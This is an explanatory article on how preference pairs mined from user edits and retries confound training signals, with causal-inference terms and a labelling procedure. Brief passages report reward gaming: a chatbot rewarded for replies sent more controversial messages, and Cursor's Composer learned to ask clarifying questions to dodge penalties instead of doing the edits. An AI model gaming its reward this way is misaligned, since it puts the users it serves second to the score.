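# Confounding in Preference Pairs Taken from User Edits and Regenerated Answers

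## How user edits and retries become training data

Preference pairs are training examples that rank one text above another. Developers of AI assistants use them to teach a language model which answers people prefer. They usually pay annotators to rank the answers, and they can also take pairs from product logs. When a user edits an answer, asks for a new one, or adds a correction and accepts the next version, a developer can count the accepted version as the better of the two. But users often supply new information along the way. The user may then have preferred the accepted version because it used that information, because the writing or reasoning was better, or both, and the pair alone does not show which.

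Take a user who asks an assistant for a pasta recipe and gets spaghetti with butter and pecorino. The user adds that the dish must be vegan. The assistant offers a second recipe, with chickpeas, lemon and olive oil, and the user accepts it. A simple pipeline would store this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A request for a pasta recipe |
| Preferred response | Pasta with chickpeas, lemon and olive oil |
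| Rejected response | Spaghetti with butter and pecorino |

No field stores the remark about vegan food. The request is the original prompt (x), the pecorino recipe is the original response (y0), and the chickpea recipe is the revised response (y1). The remark is the added context (c), which is information about the user's need that shaped the revised response but was absent from the original prompt. The three stored fields make up a mined pair, a training example that is built from logs and ranks the revised response above the original.

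The stored pair doesn't record that the user needed a vegan recipe, so someone who saw only the pair would conclude that people who ask for pasta prefer chickpeas to pecorino. The user rejected the first recipe because it wasn't vegan, however good its instructions were. The second recipe could win even if it were worse written, with vague timings and a missing step. A hand edit can omit the same information. If the user had replaced the butter and cheese with olive oil and breadcrumbs, the log would contain a human revision instead of a machine one, but it still wouldn't mention the diet.

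### From pairs to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to train on preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then train the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model. The reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single score, r(x, y).

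People supply choices, not scores, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that y1 beats y0 is the logistic function of the score difference:

P(y1 beats y0 | x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y0)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a reward model initially scores both recipes at 0.5. The difference is 0 and σ(0) is 0.5, so the model gives each recipe a 50 per cent chance of winning. After some training on mined pairs, it scores the chickpea recipe at 1.5 and the pecorino recipe still at 0.5. The difference is now 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model gives the chickpea recipe about a 73 per cent chance of winning. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the recorded winner. In this example, that loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probability,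 since only the difference matters.

The score depends only on the prompt and the response, and neither states the user's diet. Fitting can therefore account for the chickpea recipe's win only by raising its score, relative to the pecorino recipe's, for everyone who asks for pasta. The size of the resulting error depends on how many users have each need.

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the same formula. They start from the usual RLHF objective: maximise the reward while staying close to a reference model, πref, with a constant β that sets how strongly deviation counts against the result. The best policy for that objective has a closed form, and solving it for the reward gives

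r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / πref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply directly to the language model:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y1|x) / πref(y1|x)] − β log[π(y0|x) / πref(y0|x)])

A response gets a high implicit score when the model makes it more probable than the reference model did. With β at 0.1, a score gap of 1 between the recipes means that the odds of the chickpea recipe against the pecorino recipe are e^10, or about 22,000, times what they were under the reference model. A change this large can come from small changes to each token (the word fragments in which models write), because the probability of a whole recipe is a product over hundreds of tokens.

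DPO does not solve the problem of the missing remark, and it leaves no separate reward model to inspect for it. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO gives a pair more weight in the gradient the more strongly the model's implicit scores favor the rejected answer. Once a model has learned from other pairs that cheese is a sensible default for pasta, the pairs in which a user rejected cheese because of an unrecorded diet therefore get the most weight.

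### Annotated pairs and mined pairs

In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the developer samples two answers to the same prompt from the same model and asks a person which is better. The model had the same information for both answers, so they differ because of random sampling. If one pasta recipe is judged better than the other, the reason is something the model did with the request. The annotator may have private tastes, but those tastes did not influence what either answer said.

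Edits break this symmetry. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) study data that consist of a context, the model's response and the user's edit. One of their methods ranks the edit above the response and runs DPO on the result. They stress that only one of the two texts comes from the model, and that this changes both the theory and the performance. To recover the Bradley–Terry formula, they must assume that the chance of a user editing text A into text B, divided by the chance of the reverse edit, equals the ratio of the two texts' probabilities under an ideal policy for that context. For the recipes, this would mean that the relative rates at which users change pecorino to chickpeas and chickpeas to pecorino reflect which is the better reply to a bare request for pasta. That is plausible when the recorded context holds everything that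 mattered. Misra and colleagues allow the context to include the open document and even a calendar, which helps, but they also note that users may not list all their preferences in the prompt.

Some pipelines deliberately give the model extra information when it writes the preferred answer. *WildFeedback* (2024) takes conversations in which the user showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction, has GPT-4 summarise what the user seems to want, and cuts the conversation off before the response that drew the reaction. A model then writes the preferred answer with the summary in its system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the conversation). The dispreferred answer is either the original response or a new one written without the summary. The dataset keeps the summary with each pair, so later users can at least see what extra information the model had.

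*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies a closely related method to WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. The researchers count 26.5 per cent of user messages as requests for another attempt that include some feedback, so cases like the pasta one are common. They have a model rewrite its answer using the feedback, then train it to prefer the rewrite. They also condition training on a "persona", a summary of the user's tastes drawn from past conversations. A persona that mentioned veganism would supply the missing fact in the pasta case, but a persona would probably not help someone cooking once for a vegan guest.

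*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) builds its method on this unequal information. The method compares how a model behaves before and after it sees the user's next message, and trains it towards the behaviour it would have shown "in hindsight". The paper's example, though, is a user who asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets a full sentence, and complains. The complaint repeats an instruction already in the prompt, so the first answer was at fault, and a pair built from that exchange would teach the model something true. The pasta exchange has the same structure in the log. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) describes the difficulty as one of scope, since a change that a user's remark supports may hold only under some task conditions, and some remarks give no reliable basis for a lasting change.

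### Why developers want the logs

The oldest reason to train on user behavior is cost. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) trained on signals such as the length and mood of users' replies to a chatbot, because these signals need no paid annotation and come from people who resemble the future users. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues add that in normal use people rarely compare answers side by side but revise drafts all the time.

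Products can collect this feedback in large volumes. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that the autocomplete model in the code editor Cursor handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor uses acceptances and rejections as rewards, and the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training loop for Cursor's larger coding model, Composer, that can release a new version every five hours. The signals it tracks include whether edits survive in the codebase and whether users send dissatisfied follow-ups.

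Unlike an annotator, a user who will send the email or run the code also has a personal stake in getting it right. Misra and colleagues therefore assume that edits are of reasonable quality.

GitHub publicly stated its commercial interest in this data in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), dated 25 March. From 24 April the company would train on interaction data from individual users of its coding assistant, Copilot, unless they opted out; business and enterprise customers were exempt. The list of what GitHub may collect begins with "Outputs accepted or modified by you". The company argued that it had already trained on data from Microsoft employees and had seen acceptance rates rise in several programming languages. It had also learned that cleaner-looking data can produce a worse model. When GitHub first tried to train a model to predict a programmer's next edit,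 it used pull requests, which record code changes submitted for review. The model was overcautious and did worse than an untuned one, because pull requests show the finished change and not the steps towards it. GitHub fixed the problem by using recordings of volunteers at work.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent Cloud, is the most detailed industrial account. It describes training a code-completion model on the code users ended up with. The product had over 10,000 daily users, who made an average of 273 requests each a day, but the main training set was 50,000 curated examples. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent over five months as the team refined the pipeline. In a deployment to outside users, the new model's rate was 37.6 per cent, compared with 25.0 per cent for the old one.

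Those gains are large, which makes it hard to argue that such logs are mostly noise. Dong and colleagues attribute the value to knowledge that users add and the model lacked, such as domain-specific context or tacit constraints. The model learns to produce the final code from the surrounding code alone. (It is trained to imitate the final version, not to rank it against the first, but the gap in information is the same.) This works well if most users share the missing knowledge, such as the correct way to call a common library. A model should learn that kind of knowledge as a default, but not personal details such as one user's diet, and an average acceptance rate does not show how much of each it has learned.

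A signal from real users does not necessarily measure quality either. When Pang and colleagues rewarded their chatbot simply for getting a reply, the share of controversial messages rose from 17 to 24.5 per cent. At Cursor, Composer learned in training to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it did not write, and the team had to change the reward.

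### The causal vocabulary

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) describe preference data in the terms statisticians use for medical treatments. The prompt and the two responses are the treatment, and the user's verdict is the outcome.

A confounder is a variable that influences both which texts are compared and how the user judges them. In the recipe case, the confounder is the user's need for a vegan dish, which is why the second recipe has no cheese and also why the user preferred it. In a medical example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, experts ask about niche topics, so they see answers full of jargon, and they also like jargon more than lay users do. This bias can arise even when both answers respond to the same prompt, if the judges wrote the prompts themselves. Pairs with equal information on both sides can therefore still be confounded.

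A potential outcome is the verdict a user would give on a particular comparison, whether or not the comparison takes place. The vegan user has one potential outcome for a recipe with pecorino against one with chickpeas, and another for a clear vegan recipe against a muddled one. The log contains the verdict on pecorino and chickpeas, but a developer who cares about writing quality wants the verdict on the clear and muddled recipes.

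The propensity of an event is the probability that it occurs given what is known beforehand. Suppose the propensity to ask for a change after receiving a cheese recipe is 60 per cent for vegans and 2 per cent for other users. If 1,000 people, 50 of them vegan, ask for a pasta recipe and get one with cheese, there will be about 30 retries from vegans and 19 from everyone else. If each retry becomes one preference pair, vegans make up 5 per cent of the users but account for 61 per cent of the mined pairs.

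Logged bandit data record a situation, the one action a system took, and the result of that action only. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, because a gambler who pulls one lever never learns what the others would have paid. Cursor's autocomplete logs are of this type, since they show whether the user accepted the suggestion on screen but contain nothing about the suggestions the model might have made instead. A retry with a changed prompt doesn't remove this limit, even though the same user sees two answers. If a user asks for a "pasta" recipe and then for "vegan pasta", the log doesn't show what the assistant would have written first if the original prompt had mentioned the diet.

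## Sorting logged events by what the user added

To use mined pairs, a developer first sorts them by comparing the information available for each original response with the information available for its revision. In the pasta case, the word "vegan" was available only for the second recipe. If the user had pressed a "regenerate" button instead, both recipes would have come from the same request.

A practical test is whether a careful writer could have made the improvement with only the material the model had the first time. If so, the original response fell short; otherwise, the user added context. What the model had often includes earlier messages, attached files, standing instructions and stored memories as well as the original prompt. For example, a user who mentioned being vegan three messages earlier adds no new context by repeating it.

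*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) quotes two WildChat conversations that differ in what the user added. In one, a user asks how to lay out the disks of a storage server. After the answer, the user adds that the server will take in far less than half a terabyte a year and will mostly reuse existing hardware. No writer could have known that from the request. In the other, a user asks for citations and then writes, "The second one is not working." That reports a fault in the answer but doesn't change the request, and a careful writer would have supplied a working reference the first time.

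The table sorts the common events this way, using the same symbols as before (x, y0, y1 and c). Here x also includes any files and earlier messages the model had.

| Event | Information behind y0 | Information behind y1 | What the pair can teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | x | x, and y0 if it stays in the conversation | Which of two attempts at the same request is better |
| Reworded prompt, same content | x | x in clearer words, usually with y0 | How to understand an unclear request |
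| Reworded prompt with a new requirement | x | x and c, usually with y0 | How to meet the new requirement, but little about x alone |
| Complaint without correction | x | x, y0 and the news that something is wrong | How to avoid a fault, if the fault was real and y1 fixed it |
| Correction of an error that anyone could check | x | x, y0 and the right answer | A more accurate answer to x |
| Correction with facts about the user's own case | x | x, y0 and c | How to use such facts once a user supplies them |
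| Style request | x | x, y0 and c, unless x already stated the style | One user's taste, or a better default if most users share it |
| Manual edit, wording only | x | x, y0 and the user's own taste | One user's taste, or a better default if most users share it |
| Manual edit that adds facts only the user knew | x | x, y0 and c | Which details to ask for, but not how to write better from x |

Even a plain retry may give the second response more information than the first. A regenerate button can discard the first answer and run the same prompt again, but a user who retypes the request usually leaves the first answer in the conversation, so the model can keep what worked and change the rest. The developer should record which of these happened.

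Manual edits are harder to sort, because the user doesn't have to explain them. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) describes people editing drafts that a language model had written for them. Many edits changed only the wording, such as "cozy" to "comfortable" and "assistance" to "help". But participants reported correcting facts in about 31 per cent of the documents, and one replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call". Comparing the two texts would reveal that change but not the reason for it. If the prompt never mentioned how the people had talked, the model invented Zoom, and the pair can teach a model not to invent details, but not to prefer WhatsApp.

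Every row also assumes that the user accepted the revised response, which logs rarely confirm. A user who stops writing may be satisfied or may have given up. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to judge whether WildChat conversations had been completed, partly completed or not completed. The researchers then labelled 300 conversations themselves, split equally among the model's three categories. The model agreed with one annotator on 52 per cent of them and with the other on 39 per cent. The researchers estimate that agreement would be 72 and 81 per cent over the whole dataset, where the three labels are much less evenly distributed. Even so, they concluded that the model was mostly detecting how concrete the task was. Its "completed" label is therefore weak evidence that the user preferred the revised response.

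### How often users add something

Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat. They counted 40.40 per cent as new requests, 27.07 per cent as initial requests, 26.51 per cent as retries with feedback, 4.77 per cent as retries without feedback and 1.25 per cent as praise. Retries without feedback, the closest match to plain retries, were therefore about 15 per cent of all retries (4.77 out of 31.28). They became rarer still in long conversations, where 83.15 per cent of user messages after the fifth turn were retries with feedback. A developer who keeps only plain retries will discard most of the available data.

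A message classed as "with feedback" may add almost no context, though. One user in the dataset asked for a 2000-word essay and then complained, "i said 2000 + word". Jin and colleagues class this as feedback, but apart from the plus sign, it only repeats the length given in the prompt. Comparisons can also be unfair when the message is classed as "without feedback". In one of their examples, a user who had received two lists of summer-camp themes wrote "give me 20 more". That user may have liked the earlier lists. If a developer ranks the newest list above the previous one, the model learns a preference that the user never expressed.

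The "new requests" category includes some informed retries, because Jin and colleagues count any message that substantially reformulates the original request. Suppose the pasta user had started over and typed, "Give me a quick vegan dinner with chickpeas and no cheese." The need is the same and the user has added context, but a classifier could reasonably call it a new request. Huang and colleagues estimate that 36.4 per cent of later user messages in real conversations are self-contained, meaning a model could answer them without the earlier conversation. Some of those will be new topics and others full restatements of an old one, so a developer has to compare the two prompts to tell them apart. The classification prompt that Jin and colleagues used contains two user messages but not the assistant's answer, which makes it hard to tell whether a remark corrects the answer or changes the task.

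These shares also depend heavily on the definitions. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a different model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that 82 per cent were neutral, 17 per cent negative and 1 per cent positive. In the figures from Jin and colleagues, retries make up about 43 per cent of follow-ups once initial requests are excluded. The figures differ largely because Peng and colleagues looked for explicit feedback, whereas Jin and colleagues also counted refinements and clarifications. A developer who uses either figure should therefore use its definition too.

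*Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) comes closest to counting added context directly. It tests whether models can predict the change a user will ask for next. Its data come from WildChat conversations in which the assistant produced something such as code, a document or an email, excluding requests to try again that don't specify a change. Kikuta separates requests that contain information absent from the conversation, such as names, constraints or goals, from requests that don't. In one example, the assistant polishes an email asking for a training session, and the user then wants to add that the session could take place during the team's regular Monday meeting.

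The best model listed the right request among its five guesses 57 per cent of the time when the request contained nothing new and 18 per cent of the time when it did. Its overall rate was 47 per cent. These three figures fit together only if about a quarter of the requests contained new information:

0.74 × 57 + 0.26 × 18 ≈ 47

A quarter is probably too low for sorting pairs, because Kikuta counts requests to shorten or translate a text as adding nothing new. A user who asks for a shorter text, or one in Hindi, tells the model about a need that it may have had no way to infer. The 18 per cent shows that models can sometimes guess information the user has not yet given. If a need was easy to guess and the original response did not allow for it, that response was partly at fault, even though the user did add something.

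### Information for everyone and information for one user

Suppose a user asks for a sorting function and then reports that the code crashes on an empty list. The report adds new information, but everyone who asks for a sorting function wants one that doesn't crash. A model can therefore safely learn to give the repaired version by default, unlike the vegan recipe.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, built a filter for this distinction, which they also illustrate with a pasta recipe that turns out to need to be vegan. They extracted complaints, corrections and similar remarks from a collection of real conversations, then asked a model, Gemini-3-Flash, whether each remark held lessons that should apply to all future users with the same question. They told it to accept remarks about factual errors, faulty logic, safety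 problems or crucial omissions, and to reject those about taste or one user's circumstances. It accepted 47.9 per cent of the remarks.

A human annotator reviewed 165 of the verdicts and judged 86.1 per cent correct and 7.3 per cent incorrect. The annotator lacked the expertise to judge the other 6.7 per cent. Excluding those, about 92 per cent were correct. That figure may be somewhat high, since the annotator could see the model's verdict and reasoning and may have been persuaded by them. Still, the filter is accurate enough to be useful. For every 1,000 remarks, it would accept 479, and if its errors were spread evenly, about 35 of those would be personal remarks that it should have rejected.

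A developer needs two labels for each pair, one for whether the user added information and one for whether other askers would want the revised response. The filter provides only the second. Suppose a library changes one of its commands and a user reports that the assistant's code no longer runs. Every asker would want the correction, so the pair passes the filter. But if the command changed after the model was trained, the original response may have been as well reasoned as it could be, and the revised response is better only because the user supplied new information. The pair is then safe to train on but provides no evidence about reasoning.

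The filter is also strict. Its instructions give "Make it shorter" as an example of a remark to reject, although most people may also want a shorter answer. Rejecting a single remark like this is reasonable, because one user's impatience is weak evidence of what others want. But if thousands of users ask for shorter answers to the same kind of question, that is evidence for a new default, which the developer can find by counting the rejected remarks before discarding them.

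### How far to trust the labels

Most published tests of automatic labelling ask whether a message contains feedback, which is easier to define than added context. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses six labels: rephrasing, pointing out an error with a correction, pointing out an error without one, asking for clarification, positive feedback and no feedback. Two authors independently labelled about 54 conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.74 when they distinguished only positive feedback, negative feedback and no feedback, and 0.60 with all six labels. Careful readers therefore disagree fairly often about what kind of remark a user has made.

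GPT-4o-mini did much worse. On fully labelled conversations, it chose correctly among three labels 55 per cent of the time and among six labels 49 per cent of the time. Only 30 per cent of the messages it marked as negative feedback had been labelled negative by humans, and it found 58 per cent of the messages that humans had labelled negative. A better prompt with worked examples had raised its accuracy on the six labels from 22 per cent to 49 per cent. These results describe a small model from 2024 and should not be taken as a limit on current ones, though the effect of the prompt may be more lasting.

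Even perfect labels of this type would not separate information from quality. Liu and colleagues' prompt illustrates rephrasing with "By house, I mean apartments, not condo", which tells the assistant something new. Category names can also mislead because papers define them differently. Liu and colleagues define asking for clarification as wanting details that the answer lacked, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues' version of the category covers doubts such as "Are you sure?", which add nothing about the user's need. A developer who inherits a labelled dataset should read its definitions before matching its categories to the event table.

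Newer models appear to do better, although the tests are small. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, used a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, with separate labels for requests to regenerate and for clarifications from the user. They checked it on 90 conversations. For the two largest categories, no feedback and explicit praise, it reached F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.78. (F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases that it finds.) The other categories were too small to say much about. The model predicted explicit negative feedback, for example, only 15 times. They also had the model look for personal details, such as a user's age, health, relationships or plans, and it made 21 errors in 540 judgements. This result is encouraging for detecting context like the vegan diet, but simulated users wrote 60 of the 90 conversations,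 and the real users in the study tended to disclose less about themselves.

The initial split between retries and new topics is also imperfect. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports a check of 150 exchanges between students and a chatbot, with labels that included "Follow-up" and "New Context". For each of these two labels, a model's agreement (kappa) was 0.65 with one human annotator and 0.67 with the other, compared with 0.92 and 0.95 for spotting confusion. The matching figures suggest that the two labels were opposites and that "New Context" meant a change of subject, not an added fact. If so, the model was better at recognising a confused student than at telling whether the student was still on the same subject.

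### A labelling procedure

No existing classifier covers the whole event table, but a developer can combine the parts that work.

1. Save everything the model had when it wrote the original response, including files, memories and standing instructions. Save the same record for the revised response, and note whether it included the original one.
2. Decide whether the user is still pursuing the same need. Give the labelling model the whole conversation, with the assistant's answers, and check self-contained messages for restated versions of an earlier request.
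3. Have the model list each fact, constraint, goal or preference in the user's message that is absent from the saved record. Kikuta's labelling prompt asks for a list of this kind, which is easier to check than a yes or no. For a manual edit, build the list from the differences between the two texts.
4. For each item on the list, ask whether anyone with the same original prompt would want the change. Store the answer separately, so that a bug report and a dietary need don't end up under one label.
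5. Record the evidence that the user accepted the revised response, such as copying it, sending it or thanking the assistant. Mark the pair as uncertain if the user merely stopped writing.
6. Run the labelling model several times and set aside cases where it disagrees with itself. Kikuta kept an edit request only if three runs picked out the same message, and a human annotator then judged 93 of 100 accepted examples to be clear edit requests.
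7. Have people label a random sample from every category without seeing the model's answer.

Repeated runs remove unstable labels but not errors the model makes every time, so the human sample is still necessary. Kikuta's check, for instance, covered whether a message was an edit request, not whether it contained new information. The sample should be largest for pairs marked "nothing added", because the developer will treat those as fair comparisons.

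Even a small rate of labelling errors can contaminate the set of plain retries. In the proportions that Jin and colleagues found, 10,000 retries would include about 1,525 without feedback and 8,475 with it. If a labelling model wrongly marked 5 per cent of the retries with feedback as plain, those 424 retries would make up 22 per cent of the supposedly clean set. The opposite mistake, at the same rate, would remove only 76 usable pairs. In doubtful cases, it is therefore safer to assume that the user added something.

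Complaints need a separate check for whether the user was right. Peng and colleagues found users objecting to answers in which the assistant had correctly refused a harmful request. They relabelled about 572 such cases in a dataset of 186,000 examples. This correction raised their smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal from 28.5 to 90.4 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on harmless prompts, where the helpful answer should win, from 97 to 72 per cent. A developer who relabels a sensitive category like this should test the resulting model on both kinds of prompt, because a few hundred labels can determine whether it favours refusals too much or too little.

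## What a pair should measure and how added information distorts it

Labels show which mined pairs contain added context, but whether such a pair misleads a reward model also depends on what the developer wants the score to mean. Suppose that 20 per cent of the people who ask for a pasta recipe need a vegan one. For them, a vegan recipe scores 3 points more than an equally well-written recipe with cheese, and for everyone else it scores 3 points less. The points are on the Bradley–Terry scale, so a user would choose a recipe with a 3-point lead about 95 per cent of the time.

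In informed retries from the vegans, vegan recipes would beat cheese ones by about 3 points. That figure is right for the people who retried, but it is not always the one a developer needs.

### Three possible targets

The average score of a response is its score averaged over everyone who might send the same prompt:

r̄(x, y) = Σ P(c | x) · r(x, c, y), summed over every possible context c

Here r(x, c, y) is the score for a user with context c, and P(c | x) is the share of people sending x who have that context. The vegan recipe's weighted average score relative to the cheese recipe is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−3) = −1.8, so an assistant that has to answer the request without more context should offer the cheese recipe. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) define the utility of a response this way in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They treat the prompt as a partial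 description of the user's intent, which added context narrows down. They also built over 20,000 synthetic examples, paired so that for every context that favours one response, another context reverses the preference.

The score in context, r(x, c, y), applies to a user whose context is known. For a vegan, the vegan recipe scores +3. The score in context is the right target for an assistant that will have the context when it answers, whether from a stored memory, a standing instruction or the conversation itself.

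The value of asking is the improvement a developer can expect if the assistant finds out the context before it answers:

value of asking = Σ P(c | x) · max r(x, c, y) − max r̄(x, y), where each maximum is over possible responses y

Without asking, the best choice is the cheese recipe, which counts as 0. After asking, the assistant can give vegans a recipe worth 3 and everyone else the same cheese recipe, so the average gain is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use this definition to train an assistant that asks questions before it generates an image. They take a detailed description of an image, remove some of the details, and have a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant questions a simulated user and earns a reward for the share of the missing details it recovers.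 In a study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped users match a reference image more closely while asking fewer questions.

A question also takes the user's time. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) let the assistant ask only if the question's expected benefit exceeds that burden. In the pasta case, a question is worthwhile if its burden on the average user is less than 0.6 points. Whether to ask depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. In one test, a correct medical diagnosis earned ten times as much as a correct guess in an animal game, which justifies more questions. Across guessing games, diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

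Retry logs are a poor way to estimate the value of asking users for more detail. The vegans who retried gained 3 points each, five times the average gain from asking everyone. The logs also don't measure how much a question would annoy the 80 per cent who had nothing to add. Pranav M R and colleagues themselves remove details from requests, so their data don't depend on which users chose to retry. But every request in their training data lacks something, so the training doesn't cover users who have nothing to add.

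A mined pair is most useful as evidence about the score in context, if the developer keeps the context, but the comparison is still uneven. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of judging answers to vague questions, such as whether coffee is good for you. Either neither the models nor the judges know anything about the user, only the judges do, or both do. In all three, both answers are generated from the same information. A mined pair matches none of these designs because the user, who knows all of the context, is the judge, and that context shaped only the revised response.

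Malaviya and colleagues also show that the choice of target has practical consequences. Three language models agreed that 1,881 of 3,580 queries from five datasets needed more context. When the researchers supplied invented but plausible context, model judges agreed with each other 3 to 10 percentage points more often and human judges about 3 to 5 points more often. The winner changed in some comparisons between two AI models. A developer who trains on verdicts from judges who used the context and tests with judges who don't have it is therefore measuring two different things.

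### Confounder or mediator

The causal graph of a mined pair starts with the user's need. The need partly determines the original prompt, and the prompt, together with chance, determines the original response. If that response doesn't meet the need, the user adds context, and the model uses it to write the revised response. One path therefore runs from the need, through the added context, to the revised response. Another runs directly from the need to the verdict, because the user judges both responses against that need.

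For a developer who wants the average score, these two paths make added context a confounder. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) distinguishes the goal of producing texts that resemble those with good outcomes from the goal of producing texts that cause good outcomes. Vegan recipes have good outcomes in the log because vegans asked for them. If an assistant sent the same recipes to a random sample of people who want pasta, four in five would like them less than the cheese version.

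For a developer who wants to measure the value of asking a question, added context is a mediator, meaning a step on the path from cause to effect. The assistant's question brings out the context, the context changes the recipe, and the recipe changes the verdict. An analyst who compared only cases with the same context would leave out of the estimate the benefit the question was meant to bring. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats retrieved documents as mediators too in systems that search before answering, because the search affects the answer through the documents it finds.

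Collecting more logs doesn't remove confounding. In an example from Frauen and colleagues, a system sends harder questions to its larger model, which can make that model look worse than the smaller one. They also point out that if an automated judge favours long answers, collecting more of its verdicts only makes the biased estimate more precise. Similarly, a million informed retries from vegans would give a very precise estimate, but only of what vegans think of vegan recipes.

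Random assignment would remove this confounding. If a developer showed both recipes to randomly chosen people who had asked for pasta, a person's needs could no longer influence which recipes they compared, but would still influence which one they preferred. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat this remaining disagreement as variation between users, which a developer can average over. However, the average may hide a group that the default answer serves badly.

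### The information effect and the redraw effect

Suppose the revised recipe beats the original by 4 points. Some of that lead may come from the added context and some from the original having been an unlucky attempt. To separate the two, imagine a fresh response, y′, which the same model writes from the original prompt alone. Let s(y) be a response's score for this particular user's need. Then

s(y1) − s(y0) = [s(y1) − s(y′)] + [s(y′) − s(y0)]

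information effect = s(y1) − s(y′)

redraw effect = s(y′) − s(y0)

Suppose the original pecorino recipe omits a step and scores −1. A new recipe from the same prompt also contains cheese but is complete, and scores 0. The vegan recipe is equally complete and scores 3. Its 4-point lead over the original then consists of a redraw effect of 1 and an information effect of 3.

The redraw effect is usually positive even if the model hasn't changed, because people are more likely to retry after a poor answer. Suppose there are 1,000 original responses, half of them good (+1) and half poor (−1). If users retry after 30 per cent of the poor ones and 10 per cent of the good ones, there will be 150 retries after poor responses and 50 after good ones. The 200 original responses that led to retries average (50 − 150) / 200 = −0.5. Fresh responses from the same model still average 0, so the redraw effect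 is 0.5 even though the users added no information.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who found that tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves. It warns that, without a comparison group, regression to the mean is easy to mistake for the effect of a programme. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* describes a close medical parallel, in which patients tend to seek treatment, and so join a study, when their symptoms are at a peak. Those symptoms would often have eased anyway, so without a control group the treatment can seem more effective than it is.

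The effect would be zero if users retried at random, and negative if they mostly asked for another answer because they had liked the first. The user who wanted 20 more summer-camp themes may have asked for that reason.

For training, the redraw effect is mostly harmless. It reflects a real difference between a weak answer and a better one to the same prompt, which is what a reward model should learn. The effect becomes misleading when a team uses these pairs to measure progress. If the team regenerates the answers users complained about with a new model and finds them improved, it would have seen some improvement with the old model too. A fair comparison uses fresh answers from both models.

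The most important of three practical complications with the split is that a mined dataset usually contains only the revised responses that users accepted. In the example, about 100 of the 200 second answers will be good and 100 poor. If users accept 90 of the good ones and 50 of the poor ones, the accepted answers average (90 − 50) / 140 = 0.29, compared with the fresh average of 0. The formula would then give an information effect for plain retries, in which nobody added information. A developer can avoid this by including the retries in which the user rejected the second answer, or by subtracting the gap found in plain retries if users are about equally selective with plain retries and with revisions that add information.

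The second complication is that the original response often stays in the conversation, where the model can correct it. The revised response then benefits from being a second draft as well as from the added context. To separate these effects, Don-Yehiya and colleagues followed a design from Liu and colleagues and had a model revise the same answer with and without the user's feedback. The difference between the two revisions shows what the feedback contributed. Their models often fixed the problem without the feedback, but did so more often with it.

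Finally, a manual edit is written by the user rather than the model. If a user rewrites an email by hand, the difference between the edit and a fresh model response reflects both what the user knew and how well the user writes. Separating the two requires giving the model the same facts and seeing what it produces.

### When logged verdicts can be trusted

Developers can rarely rerun every conversation, so they need to know when the logs alone are enough. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt three standard conditions from causal inference. V(x; a, b) denotes a user's potential outcome for the comparison of responses a and b to prompt x.

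- Consistency: the logged verdict is the user's V(x; a, b) for the prompt and responses in the record.
- No hidden confounding: V(x; a, b) is statistically independent of which prompt and responses the user actually received.
- Overlap: every combination of prompt and responses has a probability above 0 and below 1.

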